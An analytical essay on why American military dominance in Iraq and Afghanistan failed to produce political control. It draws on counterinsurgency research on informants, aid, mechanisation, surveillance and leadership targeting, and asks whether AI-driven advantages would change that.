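# Iraq and Afghanistan: why military dominance did not become political control, and whether AI would change that

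## What did the United States win in Afghanistan and Iraq, and what did it fail to get?

The United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 and Iraq in March 2003. In both countries American forces and their allies overthrew the government within weeks, then spent years trying to set up a new one that could run the country without them. American troops fought in Afghanistan until August 2021, when the Taliban, the Islamist movement they had driven from Kabul in 2001, retook the capital. They stayed in Iraq until December 2011 and returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had overrun much of the north. They ended that second mission on 30 September 2026.

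The difference between military dominance and political control is central to both histories. Military dominance is the ability to defeat any organised armed force that an opponent can field. Political control is the ability to decide who governs a territory and to get people to obey those rulers without constant fighting. The two often go together, so they are easy to confuse. People obey a government partly from fear and partly because they believe it has the right to rule. A government with this second kind of support, called legitimacy, needs far fewer soldiers.

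Occupation is control of a territory by a foreign power that does not claim it as its own. In the narrow legal sense, the occupation of Iraq lasted only until June 2004, and the United States never declared one in Afghanistan. The wider sense, which fits these wars, also covers the years when US forces kept a new local government in power. An insurgency is an armed campaign against a government or occupier by fighters who live among the population. Counterinsurgency is the military, police and political effort to defeat it.

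### Two short invasions

The Taliban had ruled most of Afghanistan since 1996 and sheltered al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's network, which killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush demanded that the Taliban close the training camps, hand over al-Qaeda's leaders and release the foreigners they were holding. On 7 October, in the White House's *Presidential Address to the Nation* (2001), he announced that the Taliban had met none of these demands and that air strikes had begun.

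The American military had no ready plan for a ground war in Afghanistan, so it improvised one that relied on Afghan fighters for infantry. A few hundred Special Forces soldiers and CIA officers joined the Northern Alliance, a coalition of Afghan militias already at war with the Taliban, and called in air strikes for its commanders. The first Special Forces team reached the north on 19 October. Mazar-i-Sharif fell on 9 November, Kabul four days later, and Kandahar, the Taliban's home city, in early December. The campaign took less than ten weeks, but the leaders of the Taliban and al-Qaeda escaped, most of them into Pakistan.

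In Iraq, the coalition fought a conventional war against the Iraqi army. It sent roughly 130,000 American and 45,000 British troops, with small Australian and Polish contingents. The ground war began on 20 March 2003. By the next afternoon, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2003), American columns were close to 100 miles inside the country and coalition aircraft had flown more than 1,000 sorties. Baghdad fell on 9 April, less than three weeks after the ground war began.

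At that briefing a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, why Iraqis would not hunker down under the bombs, as Britons, Germans and Vietnamese had done. Rumsfeld answered that Iraqis were a repressed people and would see that the attack was on the regime, not on them. He also predicted that those who obeyed Saddam Hussein out of fear would stop once they no longer feared him. He was right about Saddam, but people who stop obeying one ruler do not automatically obey the next, and nothing in the war plan could make Iraqis do so.

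### Afghanistan from 2001 to the present

In December 2001 a United Nations conference in Bonn set up an interim Afghan administration under Hamid Karzai. Afghans adopted a constitution in 2004, elected Karzai president the same year and chose a parliament in 2005. But the new government was absent from much of the countryside, and warlords with thousands of armed men often made the final decisions in the provinces. The early years were still fairly quiet, with about 100 security incidents across the whole country in the worst weeks of 2004. Then the Taliban, who had regrouped in Pakistan, began a series of offensives, and by 2009 there were more than 900 incidents in the worst weeks.

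NATO took over the international force around Kabul and by the end of 2006 had extended its command to the whole country. President Barack Obama sent a surge of troops between 2009 and 2011, and US commandos killed bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011. NATO ended its combat mission in December 2014 and left a smaller force to train and support the Afghan army.

In February 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha without the Afghan government's participation. The United States agreed to withdraw its troops within fourteen months, and the Taliban agreed to stop al-Qaeda and similar groups from using Afghan soil against the United States and its allies. President Joe Biden delayed the withdrawal by a few months but went ahead with it. The Taliban launched an offensive as the troops left, the Afghan army and government collapsed, and Taliban fighters entered Kabul on 15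 August 2021. The last American soldiers flew out on 30 August.

The Taliban have governed ever since. They have consolidated power and allow no meaningful national elections, according to ETV Bharat's *Afghanistan Under The Taliban* (2026). ABC News' *Taliban leaders mark 5 years in power in Afghanistan* (2026) reports that only Russia has formally recognised them and that they keep girls over 12 out of school. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, estimates that the ban on secondary schooling has shut out about 2.4 million girls.

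Afghanistan is nevertheless calmer under the Taliban. The UN mission in Kabul acknowledges "tangible benefits for many Afghans" from the drop in fighting, and some residents of the capital told reporters they felt safer, in ABC News' *Afghanistan marks 5 years under Taliban with safer streets, pleas for jobs* (2026). A good part of the calm comes from the Taliban, who were the main insurgents, no longer fighting. Obedience is also weak evidence of legitimacy under a government that makes arbitrary arrests, as the UN's human rights rapporteur says this one does. But if political control means that a government can get its rules obeyed without constant fighting, the Taliban have achieved it within five years, while the American-backed republic failed to in twenty.

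### Iraq from 2003 to the present

American officials governed Iraq directly for fourteen months through the Coalition Provisional Authority, which dissolved the Iraqi army in one of its first orders. By the summer of 2003 an insurgency had begun. Several separate groups fought the Americans: people who had served the old regime, Sunni Islamists, who soon formed a branch of al-Qaeda, and Shia militias, some of them with Iranian weapons. The Authority handed sovereignty to an Iraqi interim government in June 2004, and in 2005 Iraqis voted three times, to elect an assembly, approve a constitution and choose a parliament.

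In February 2006 bombers destroyed the dome of a Shia shrine in Samarra, and the violence grew into a civil war between Sunni and Shia. The violence fell steeply after 2007, the year of an American troop surge. The US and Iraqi governments agreed in 2008 that US forces would leave by the end of 2011, and the last convoy crossed into Kuwait on 18 December that year.

Two and a half years later the Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. According to *Inherent Resolve Mission in Iraq and Syria Transitioning* (Garamone, 2024), an official American account, the group was close to Baghdad when an international coalition stopped it. Iraqi troops did the ground fighting, while the coalition supplied air power, intelligence and training (Yeni Safak, *US ends 23-year military presence in Iraq after long conflict*). The Islamic State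 lost its Iraqi territory in 2017. The coalition stayed to hunt what was left of the group and ended its mission in September 2026. The United States will still provide some training and intelligence, according to a Pentagon statement quoted in Mint's *‘Military mission that defeated ISIS’ ends*.

The coalition left Iraq with an elected government that does not command all the armed men in its territory. Most of the Iran-aligned factions run brigades inside the Popular Mobilization Forces, an umbrella of mostly Shia armed groups that formed in 2014 to fight the Islamic State. The state pays these forces, but the factions keep their own chains of command. According to estimates in Shafaq News' *Asaib Ahl Al-Haq joins Iraq's cabinet as hardliners reject disarmament deadline*, the factions' political wings and allies hold roughly 60 to 70 of parliament's 329 seats. In October 2026 parliament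 made Laith al-Khazali deputy prime minister. He is a senior leader of Asaib Ahl al-Haq, an armed faction that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation.

Ali al-Zaidi, the businessman who became prime minister in May 2026, has promised to bring all the factions' weapons under state control by the end of June 2027, but it is doubtful that he can. His security adviser conceded in November that two groups were still "a bit rigid", according to The National's *No deadline for disarming militias this year, says Iraqi Prime Minister's aide* (2026). Rasheed and Georgy (2026) reported in *Iraqi leader's planned crackdown on pro-Iran militias is riskiest move yet* that al-Zaidi had told his forces to prepare to confront Kataib Hezbollah, the most powerful faction, which officials accuse of stealing state oil on a large scale.

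The quarrel became a standoff over Jurf al-Sakher, a district south of Baghdad that Kataib Hezbollah has held for more than a decade. The government ordered the army and police to take it, and the group refused to leave. Gornall, in *Standoff With Kataeb Hezbollah Tests Iraq’s Plan To Disarm Militias*, cited reports that Prime Minister al-Zaidi had met the Iranian general who commands the Quds Force, the foreign-operations arm of the Revolutionary Guards, and that the two might have a deal for the group to withdraw. Neither side confirmed it.

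### The stated aims and what became of them

American leaders said fairly precisely what they wanted from each war. In his address of October 2001, Bush set narrow aims: to stop terrorists from using Afghanistan as a base, attack the Taliban's military power, and bring al-Qaeda to justice, while providing food and medicine to Afghans. The war plan also had a later stage, in which the United States would stabilise the country and help Afghans build a free society. Bush later wrote in his memoirs that he had changed his mind about nation building and come to embrace it.

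In Iraq, the United States had a political aim from the first night of the war. Bush (2003), in *Address to the Nation on Iraq*, told Americans that helping Iraqis achieve a "united, stable, and free country" would take a sustained commitment. Two days later Rumsfeld listed eight objectives, the last being a representative government that would not threaten its neighbours.

| War | Stated aim | Outcome by November 2026 |
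| --- | --- | --- |
| Afghanistan | Deny terrorists a base | Yes, for almost twenty years. Less certain since: in July 2022 a US drone killed al-Qaeda's leader at a house in central Kabul. |
| Afghanistan | Bring al-Qaeda's leaders to justice | Partly, and slowly. Bin Laden lived until 2011, in Pakistan. |
| Afghanistan | Free the detained foreigners | Yes. Eight foreign aid workers got out in November 2001. |
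| Afghanistan | Break the Taliban's military power | Yes, in under ten weeks. The Taliban then rebuilt it and retook the country. |
| Afghanistan | Bring relief to Afghans | Yes, while the money lasted. Access to health care rose from 9 per cent of the population to over 60 per cent by 2010. |
| Afghanistan | A stable country and a free society (in the war plan, not the address) | No. Such stability as there is came with the Taliban, who hold no national elections. |
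| Iraq | End Saddam Hussein's regime | Yes, in three weeks, and it never returned. |
| Iraq | Eliminate weapons of mass destruction | There were none to eliminate. American inspectors found no stockpiles. |
| Iraq | Drive out terrorists | No. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch grew up after the invasion, and its successor held Mosul for three years. |
| Iraq | Collect intelligence on terrorist networks and on the illicit weapons trade (two aims) | Mostly secret, so outsiders cannot judge. |
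| Iraq | End sanctions and deliver aid | Largely. The UN lifted most sanctions in May 2003. |
| Iraq | Secure the oil fields for Iraqis | Yes in 2003, with little damage. An Iraqi intelligence report describes thefts since 2021 in an area under a faction's control, as Gornall notes. |
| Iraq | Representative self-government | Partly. Iraqis still elect their parliament, but armed factions sit in it. |
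| Iraq | No threat to its neighbours | Partly. The state has invaded nobody, but militias have attacked Gulf energy sites, as The National reported. |
| Iraq | Territorial integrity | Yes on the map. The Islamic State held as much as a third of the country at its height. |

The United States achieved more in Afghanistan and Iraq than people usually acknowledge. Al-Qaeda lost the Afghan camps where it had prepared the 2001 attacks and did not regain them while American troops were in the country. Saddam Hussein had invaded two neighbouring countries, and no Iraqi government since has invaded any. Iraqis have voted in several parliamentary elections since 2005, and prime ministers have handed power to successors, which is rare in the region.

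The United States mostly succeeded at things an army can do by itself, such as toppling a regime, seizing an oil field or driving an organisation out of its camps. The aims it missed or only partly achieved depended on what millions of Afghans and Iraqis would do over the following years, and on whom they would obey. The exception was eliminating Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, which did not exist.

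The United States wanted to decide what kind of government Iraq and Afghanistan would each have, and who would be kept out of it. In Afghanistan, it wanted above all to keep the Taliban from ruling. Even by this standard, which is more modest than political control, Iraq was a partial success at best and Afghanistan was a failure. One could object that the United States never wanted political control and so cannot have failed to get it. Rumsfeld said in 2003 that the objective was "not conquest or colonization". The objection is fair for Iraq, where a government that Washington dislikes may still be the representative government it said it wanted.

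### Why winning the war was not enough

The two wars matter to the debate about artificial intelligence because some arguments in it move quickly from winning to ruling. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Forethought, a research organisation, names military dominance as one obvious route to such an advantage and explores another, in which the country that leads in AI outgrows all the others economically. By Bostrom's definition, a power that could beat every army but not govern would not have a decisive strategic advantage. The open question is how much must be added to military dominance to produce one. In April 2003 no force in Iraq could stand against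 the American army, but that settled very little about who would govern the country. We need to know what the Americans lacked to judge whether AI would supply it, and if it would, the two wars are a poor guide to the future.

Four limits explain most of this failure. The first is the identification problem. American soldiers could destroy whatever they could find, but insurgents lived among civilians and looked like them. The second is the force ratio, the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants, because holding ground takes people on every road and in every town. The third is the need for a local partner. Foreign troops eventually go home, so an occupier needs the country to have a government and army that will last without it. The fourth is resolve, which is how much loss a side will bear before it gives up. The occupier has to keep spending money and losing lives for as long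 as all this takes, and Afghans and Iraqis, who had nowhere else to go, had reason to bear more than American voters. These limits make one another worse. An army that cannot tell an insurgent from his neighbour needs more soldiers, and sending more soldiers exhausts patience at home sooner. Local police might know the neighbour by name, but they are unlikely to risk their lives for a government they expect to fall.

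## Why could the strongest army in the world not find its enemies?

The identification problem for American troops was that an insurgent exposed himself for only a few minutes at a time, while he planted a bomb or fired a rifle. Once he hid the weapon, they could not tell him from a farmer or a shopkeeper.

Local people usually knew who the fighters were. A man who makes bombs needs somewhere to sleep and somewhere to keep the explosives, so his relatives and neighbours tend to have a fair idea of what he does. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) quotes a Shia sheikh in Tal Afar, a town in northern Iraq, who told his Sunni colleagues at a council meeting in 2006 that the fighters "don't pop up from the ground". He added that some of his colleagues knew who the fighters were.

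An army that cannot get insurgents' names from local people can still act, but only against whole groups. It can arrest every man of fighting age in a street, or shell the village from which a shot came. If soldiers are as likely to arrest a man who has done nothing as the bomber next door, he gains nothing by keeping clear of the bomber, who may at least offer him protection. Some people who had stayed out of the fight then start to help the insurgents, attacks increase, and the army faces more enemies it still cannot identify.

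### Why people inform on the weaker side

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) explains who informs, and when. This kind of war has no front lines. Soldiers may visit a village by day and rebels by night, and helping either side can get a villager killed by the other, so villagers have to consider who will be there that night before they talk. They will therefore inform for the side that controls their village, which can protect them if they talk and punish them if they do not, and they will name supporters of the other side.

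Kalyvas calls violence selective when a side picks out individuals for what they have done, and indiscriminate when it punishes a whole village or group. Selective violence requires information, and it deters people because they can avoid it by complying. Indiscriminate violence drives people to the other side, wherever that side can offer them some safety, because complying does not protect them.

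Surprisingly, the theory predicts little selective killing in the places that the two sides contest most. Control there is evenly split, so nobody dares to inform and neither side can pick its targets. Most selective killing should occur where one side has more control but its enemies are still around. Kalyvas checked this against a village-by-village record he compiled of killings in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the German occupation and the civil war that began under it. The killings broadly followed the pattern.

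A foreign army needs information to gain control of a place, but nobody there will give it information until it has control. A platoon that drove through an Iraqi town at noon and was back on its base by evening controlled the town for roughly as long as it was there.

Informers also have their own motives. Kalyvas found that people often denounced their neighbours over land, money or old insults. Foreigners are easy to use for this because they cannot tell which tips come from feuds. In *No Good Men Among the Living* (2014), the journalist Anand Gopal described Afghan strongmen who, in the first years of the war, told American forces that their personal rivals were Taliban. The Americans raided some of these rivals, who had been on the new government's side.

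In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that armies often use indiscriminate violence, even if it backfires, because it takes much less effort than finding out who did what. He expects it where one side is far stronger than the other and information is scarce, which fairly describes Iraq in 2003. He also argues that most armies eventually switch to selective violence, and the Americans did become much more selective as the war went on.

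Indiscriminate violence may not always backfire, as the theory suggests it does. Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) examines Russian shelling of Chechen villages between 2000 and 2005, much of it close to random. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by about 24 per cent relative to similar unshelled villages. In Iraq, however, Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) found the pattern Kalyvas would expect. Attacks on Coalition forces rose in a district after those forces killed civilians there, and fell after insurgents killed civilians there.

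A foreign army may have an even harder time. In a survey experiment in Afghanistan published in 2013, Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai found that harm by NATO forces made Pashtun villagers more favourable to the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not make them more favourable to NATO. People seem to forgive their own side more readily. The Chechen result may hold only for an army that is willing to terrify a population into silence and does not much care what people think of it afterwards. The United States did care, because it wanted Afghans and Iraqis to vote for and support the governments it was setting up.

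### A model of the choice to inform

Berman and colleagues built a three-player mathematical model of the idea that civilians decide the outcome, based on an earlier economic model of street gangs. The government wants less violence, and it chooses how much to spend on local services (*g*) and how much effort to put into soldiers and policing (*m*). At the same time, the insurgents choose how much violence to attempt against the government (*v*). The civilians, whom the model treats as a single community, then decide whether to tell the government what they know. They move last because they can make a phone call immediately, while clinics and ambushes take preparation. The community has some preference for being ruled by the insurgents (*n*), and only the community knows exactly how strong that preference is.

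If the government ends up in control, the community enjoys the services but has to live under rulers it may dislike, so it gains *g* − *n*. If the insurgents end up in control, the community loses the services and suffers from the violence, so it gets −*v*. It therefore informs when *g* − *n* is greater than −*v*, which is the same as

*n* < *g* + *v*.

Suppose, in made-up units, that a town's preference for the insurgents is worth 5, government services are worth 2 and avoiding the violence is worth 2. The town keeps quiet, because 5 is more than the other two combined. If the government raises the services to 4, those two total 6, and somebody phones in a tip because the town now has more to lose, even though it likes the government no better than before.

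The probability that the government controls the area is the probability that the community informs, multiplied by a factor that rises from zero towards one as *m* increases. In this model, the government therefore has no chance of control unless it has both soldiers and information. More violence by the insurgents does more damage to the government, but it also makes their neighbours readier to inform. When services improve, the neighbours are already closer to informing, so the insurgents do best to attack less. The main prediction is therefore that spending on services people want will reduce violence, if everything else about the place stays the same. That reduction would make the spending worthwhile even for a government that cared nothing for civilians.

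The prediction depends on the assumption that services stop if the insurgents take over. Berman and colleagues show that it would fail if the government paid for all services regardless of who controlled the area. American policy was to attach conditions to the services. In a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials who could approve such projects in Afghanistan, 61 per cent said they would halt one if local people gave more support to the insurgents.

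To test the model, Berman and colleagues used military records of 168,730 attacks in Iraq's 104 districts between February 2004 and December 2008, mostly on Coalition and Iraqi government forces. They compared the attacks with American spending on local projects, which totaled about $3.1 billion. Nearly all of the money came from the Commander's Emergency Response Program, which let officers pay for local needs such as repairs to schools, clinics and water systems.

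Districts that received more money had more attacks, but commanders were sending money where they expected trouble, which is also where it should go under the model. Berman and colleagues looked instead at how each district changed from one half-year to the next, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the district. An extra dollar per resident went with about one fewer attack per 100,000 people over the half-year. The whole effect came from 2007 and 2008, when an extra dollar went with about 1.6 fewer attacks. The average over the full period was 59 attacks per 100,000 people per half-year. For the earlier years, they found no effect distinguishable from zero.

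Projects costing $50,000 or less also reduced violence almost six times as much per dollar as the programme as a whole. Officers could approve these with less paperwork from above, so their choices were more likely to reflect what their units had learned locally. Berman and colleagues found no evidence that the large reconstruction schemes, which received most of the money America spent on rebuilding Iraq, reduced violence.

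This is good evidence that small aid projects helped in Iraq after 2006, but weaker evidence for the model's explanation. In 2007 American units moved out of their big bases, set up more than 60 outposts across Baghdad and began to patrol more on foot. They probably learned what people wanted, as the model requires, but there were also more of them, which could also have reduced attacks. Berman and colleagues tried to allow for this by using spending on large projects, which need guarding, as a rough measure of where the troops were, and the result for small projects survived. The data cover only aid and attacks, so the tips that are supposed to connect them are an inference. For Afghanistan, *Hearts and minds cannot be bought* reached the opposite conclusion about reconstruction.

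### Did armoured vehicles make it worse?

Armies used to defeat insurgencies more often. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, each a guerrilla war with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The great powers won about 81 per cent of theirs before the First World War and 40 per cent after it. Weaker states' success rate fell from 80 per cent to 33 per cent, so the cause can hardly be peculiar to the great powers.

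Lyall and Wilson argue that mechanization made it harder for armies to find insurgents. A nineteenth-century army took most of its food and fodder from the people around it, often by force. This was miserable for the people, but it meant that soldiers dealt with them constantly and learned their languages, their quarrels and who might collaborate. A modern army brings in its fuel, spare parts and even fast food from abroad. Many of its soldiers drive and repair vehicles, and the rest live on large guarded bases. Few of them have any reason to talk to local people, so the army loses the information that older armies picked up while taking supplies.

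They measured mechanisation as the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the year before the war began, and sorted the armies into four bands. For wars after 1917, the expected chance of victory was about half as high in the most mechanised band as in the least mechanised. The margin of error is wide, from a reduction of 7 per cent to one of 89 per cent. The result held when they compared wars within the same decade, and when they controlled for region and for whether the state was newly independent. States that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while states that used fewer or none won 41 of 103.

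Lyall and Wilson also found that being a foreign occupier cut the expected chance of winning by 59 per cent, and that facing insurgents with both foreign aid and a refuge across the border cut it by 87 per cent. They detected no effect from mountains, which people often blame for the failure in Afghanistan.

They then compared two American divisions that served next to each other in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was the most heavily mechanised unit in the army. The 101st Air Assault Division had few vehicles, most of them unarmoured Humvees, so its soldiers walked.

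| | 101st Air Assault | 4th Infantry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Population of its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Patrols a day | 200 to 250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles, by a larger task force of 35,000 that included the division |
| Arrests a day | 11 | 33 |
| Attacks a day | About 5, and falling | The most of any American division, and rising |
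| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The 101st also recorded how many tips it received, a figure missing from the aid study. Its patrols handed out the number of an anonymous telephone line, and tips from local people rose from none in May 2003 to about 150 a week in September and 370 a week by January. The 4th Infantry Division arrested nearly 10,000 people during its tour. The army's inspector general concluded that the division was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers could not work out who mattered.

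The comparison is less clean than the table suggests. The 4th Infantry Division had Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and home to many of his generals. The 101st's area had a large Kurdish population, with 70,000 Kurdish fighters on hand. Berman and colleagues found that Kurdish areas were quiet, and that a district voting entirely for Sunni parties would be expected to have about fifteen times as many attacks as one with no Sunni votes. Population differences could therefore explain much of the gap between the two divisions. Wilson had also been a war planner for the 101st. He and Lyall call the comparison suggestive, and by one of their own measures it even goes against their argument, since the 101st brought 161 helicopters to Iraq and the 4th Infantry Division brought 96.

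The town of Sharqat is some evidence against this objection. A river divides it, and the 101st patrolled the eastern half on foot while the 4th Infantry Division occasionally drove through the western half. The west grew so lawless that the mayor repeatedly asked for the 101st to take over the whole town, but he was refused. This is only one town, and Lyall and Wilson got the story from an American officer, but the two halves can't have been very different to begin with.

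The statistical result also may not show cause and effect. States may send their helicopters and armour to the wars that are hardest to win, in which case the difficulty of the war explains the use of machines. Nationalism, which spread over the same century as engines, could also explain the result. The data don't measure it directly, although comparing wars within the same decade removes some of the problem. *Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl 2023) used new data for 1989 to 2016 and found no relation between how mechanised an army was and how many civilians died. This counts somewhat against the theory, because an army that lacks information should kill more civilians by mistake, unless the extra fighting power of machines offsets the effect.

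Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* describes a better test, based on the rotation of American and British units through Iraq. Its author and Jacob Walden concluded that how commanders used a unit should be considered along with how many vehicles it had. That seems right. A commander can order men out of their vehicles, but he then has fewer men to spare and more of them die. The approach that brought the 101st 370 tips a week also contributed to its losing more than twice as many soldiers as its neighbour.

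### What the new technology could and could not see

Lyall and Wilson wrote that there were no technological shortcuts to this kind of local knowledge. The United States spent both wars looking for some. In *What Have We Learned from the 9/11 Wars?*, Schroden (2026), an analyst who followed the Afghan war for thirteen years while it was going on, describes how much American drones improved. The Americans invaded Afghanistan with a handful of drones, only some of them armed. The best known, the Predator, had first flown seven years earlier, and its single forward-looking camera showed the ground as if through a drinking straw. By the end of the war, American drones carried wide-angle cameras, radar that could see through cloud, and receivers that intercepted communications over large areas.

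The military hoped to use wide-area cameras to go after bombers directly. An aircraft circled over a city and recorded everything that moved across several square miles. When a bomb went off, analysts could run the recording backwards and trace the car that had delivered it back to the house it came from. This narrowed the search greatly. But people and cars appeared only as dots, so analysts could not tell who was driving, whether he knew what was in the boot, or who in the house had sent him.

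The army used biometrics to identify people, even if they gave false names. Soldiers with hand-held devices recorded the fingerprints, irises and faces of people at checkpoints, in prisons and on village patrols, and compared them with prints that technicians had lifted from bomb fragments. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Defense Biometrics* (2012) that American forces had enrolled more than 1.1 million people in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2011, and had used the records to identify about 3,000 enemy combatants. This helped, because many of those combatants would otherwise have passed through checkpoints, but they amounted to fewer than three for every thousand people enrolled. The records could show that soldiers had met a man before, and sometimes that he had touched a bomb, but not that he had just joined the insurgency.

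Mobile phones gave away more, because a phone shows where its owner is and whom he calls. But tracking a phone did not prove who was carrying it. On 2 September 2010 American aircraft bombed a convoy in Takhar, in northern Afghanistan, and killed ten people. The target was a Taliban official called Muhammad Amin, whose phones the Americans believed they had been tracking. Kate Clark, who investigated the strike for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, concluded in *The Takhar Attack* (2011) that they had instead killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had given up fighting and was campaigning for a relative in the parliamentary election. People in the district knew him well. Amin was alive in Pakistan, where the researcher Michael Semple interviewed him. The American military continued to insist that it had hit the right man.

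Special-operations forces combined these sources. Before the wars, Schroden notes, they did not routinely work with the intelligence agencies on operations, and counterterrorism units mostly rehearsed for single events such as hijackings. In Iraq, General Stanley McChrystal put soldiers and analysts from many agencies in the same room. A team would raid a house, seize the phones and papers, have analysts examine them within hours, and raid the next house the same night, before the people in it had heard about the first raid. By McChrystal's own account, his force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006.

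Schroden concludes from this record that the United States is impressively good at tactical and technical innovation, but that this habit has harmed it. He argues that it has tied American forces to an approach built on killing, which comes from theories about physical systems, and has blinded them to how poorly that approach works against resilient human networks. A machine stops when it loses enough parts, but an insurgent group that loses a bomb-maker recruits another, often from the family or village that the raid has just angered. Lamb and Franco (2015), in *National-Level Coordination and Implementation*, a study for the Pentagon's own university, wrote that the two campaigns "arguably generated as many terrorists as they eliminated".

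Schroden sees the same failing in America's 2026 war on Iran. After more than 10,000 strikes, Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz in August. But Iran, a state with an army and a coastline, was easy to find, so the case illustrates the limits of bombing more than the difficulty of identifying enemies.

Iraq is the harder case for his view. Violence there fell steeply when the raids were most intense, and the journalist Bob Woodward gave the secret operations much of the credit in *The War Within* (2008). The raids surely weakened al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch. But the extra American troops arrived in the same months, and tribesmen in Anbar province had already begun telling the Americans who the insurgents were, so it is very hard to say how much the raids would have achieved alone.

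The technology with perhaps the best evidence behind it was the ordinary mobile phone, in the hands of civilians. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), Shapiro and Nils Weidmann compared the spread of Iraq's mobile network from 2004 to 2009 with the record of attacks. They found that insurgent violence fell when coverage arrived, both across whole districts and around individual new towers. Coverage could also have increased violence, since insurgents use phones to coordinate and to set off bombs. One explanation for the fall is that civilians could now inform without being seen talking to a soldier. Another is that the Americans had more calls to intercept. The study cannot fully separate the two.

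The Taliban evidently thought that phones hurt them, because from 2008 they forced Afghan companies to switch off their towers at night and blew up some of those that stayed on. But mobile coverage does not reduce violence everywhere. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach's *Technology and Collective Action* (2013) found more violence in African areas with coverage than in areas without it. Unlike much of Africa, Iraq had a powerful army that could act on a call within hours. This difference fits the model of Berman and colleagues, in which a tip is useless without soldiers to act on it.

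### Does killing the leaders work?

Much of this machinery existed to find commanders. Patrick Johnston made the best case for targeting them in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012). He compared attempts that killed or captured an insurgent leader with attempts that narrowly failed. He reasoned that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds, so the two groups of wars should otherwise be alike. In 118 attempts from 90 campaigns, governments that killed or captured the leader were more likely to win, and violence afterwards was lower.

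Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009), which covers 298 cases of leadership targeting between 1945 and 2004, reached the opposite conclusion. Groups that lost a leader were no more likely to collapse than groups that did not, and large, old and religious groups were especially hard to break. Johnston's design is stronger, because governments may target leaders mainly in the groups that are hardest to beat, which would make targeting look less effective than it is in Jordan's comparison. But the Taliban closely match the groups Jordan found most likely to survive, and Johnston's result is an average that does not rule out such exceptions.

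The two wars fit Jordan's argument better. American aircraft killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, in June 2006, and the second half of that year was among the worst periods of the war. In June 2010 General Raymond Odierno, the commander of American forces in Iraq, said that 34 of the group's 42 top leaders had been killed or captured in about ninety days. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi took over that spring, and four years later his organisation held Mosul. An American drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, in May 2016, and his successor, Hibatullah Akhundzada, was in charge when the Taliban took Kabul.

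Both organisations might have won sooner if their old leaders had lived. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch was certainly very weak in 2010, and American forces left Iraq the following year, so the raids may have worked until they stopped. This is a reasonable argument, but it implies that the raids had to go on indefinitely.

### What became of the biometric records

The main American database of fingerprints and iris scans was in the United States, and there is no sign that the Taliban ever got into it. But they captured some of the hand-held devices used to collect the data in August 2021, as *The Intercept* reported within days, citing American military officials. Experts disagreed at the time about how much anyone could extract from them. A group of German researchers found part of the answer by buying several such devices on eBay. One of them, which cost $68, still held the names, photographs,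 fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq, according to Kashmir Hill and colleagues in the *New York Times* (2022). Its last recorded use was near Kandahar in 2012.

The Afghan government's own records were probably the greater danger. Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori reported in *MIT Technology Review* (2021) that the payroll system of the Afghan army and police held about half a million records. Each had some forty pieces of information, including the names of the person's relatives and of the elders who had vouched for him at recruitment. The United States had funded the system to stop commanders from drawing wages for nonexistent soldiers. Human Rights Watch concluded in March 2022 that the Taliban controlled this system and several others that foreign donors had left behind, and might already have used the data against opponents in some cases.

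There is little public evidence that the Taliban used databases to find their former enemies. The UN mission in Afghanistan recorded at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces between August 2021 and June 2023, despite an amnesty the Taliban had announced. Its figures do not show how the killers found their victims, though they may have used a database to find some of them. But the Taliban controlled almost every village by then, and on Kalyvas's account they would have had little need of a database, because the neighbours knew who had served in the army and now had good reason to tell them.

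## Would more troops have been enough?

An army that cannot identify insurgents can try to protect everyone else instead. With soldiers or police on every street day and night, insurgents have fewer chances to bury bombs in the road, and residents have less reason to fear that insurgents will come to their homes after dark. This takes a very large force, and a common view of both wars is that the United States never sent enough troops.

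The argument over troop numbers in Iraq began before the invasion. On 25 February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told a senator that the operation would need "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress that this was "wildly off the mark". *The Numbers Racket* (The American Interest, 2006) points out that critics of the war have since treated Shinseki's answer as the number the United States should have sent.

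### Where the figure of 20 per 1,000 came from

Soldiers used to estimate that it took ten or twelve of them to contain one guerrilla. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), James Quinlivan argued that troop numbers should be based on the size of the population instead. Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American military, reasoned that the forces that protect villages and cut insurgents off from food and recruits have to be wherever people live, however many insurgents there are.

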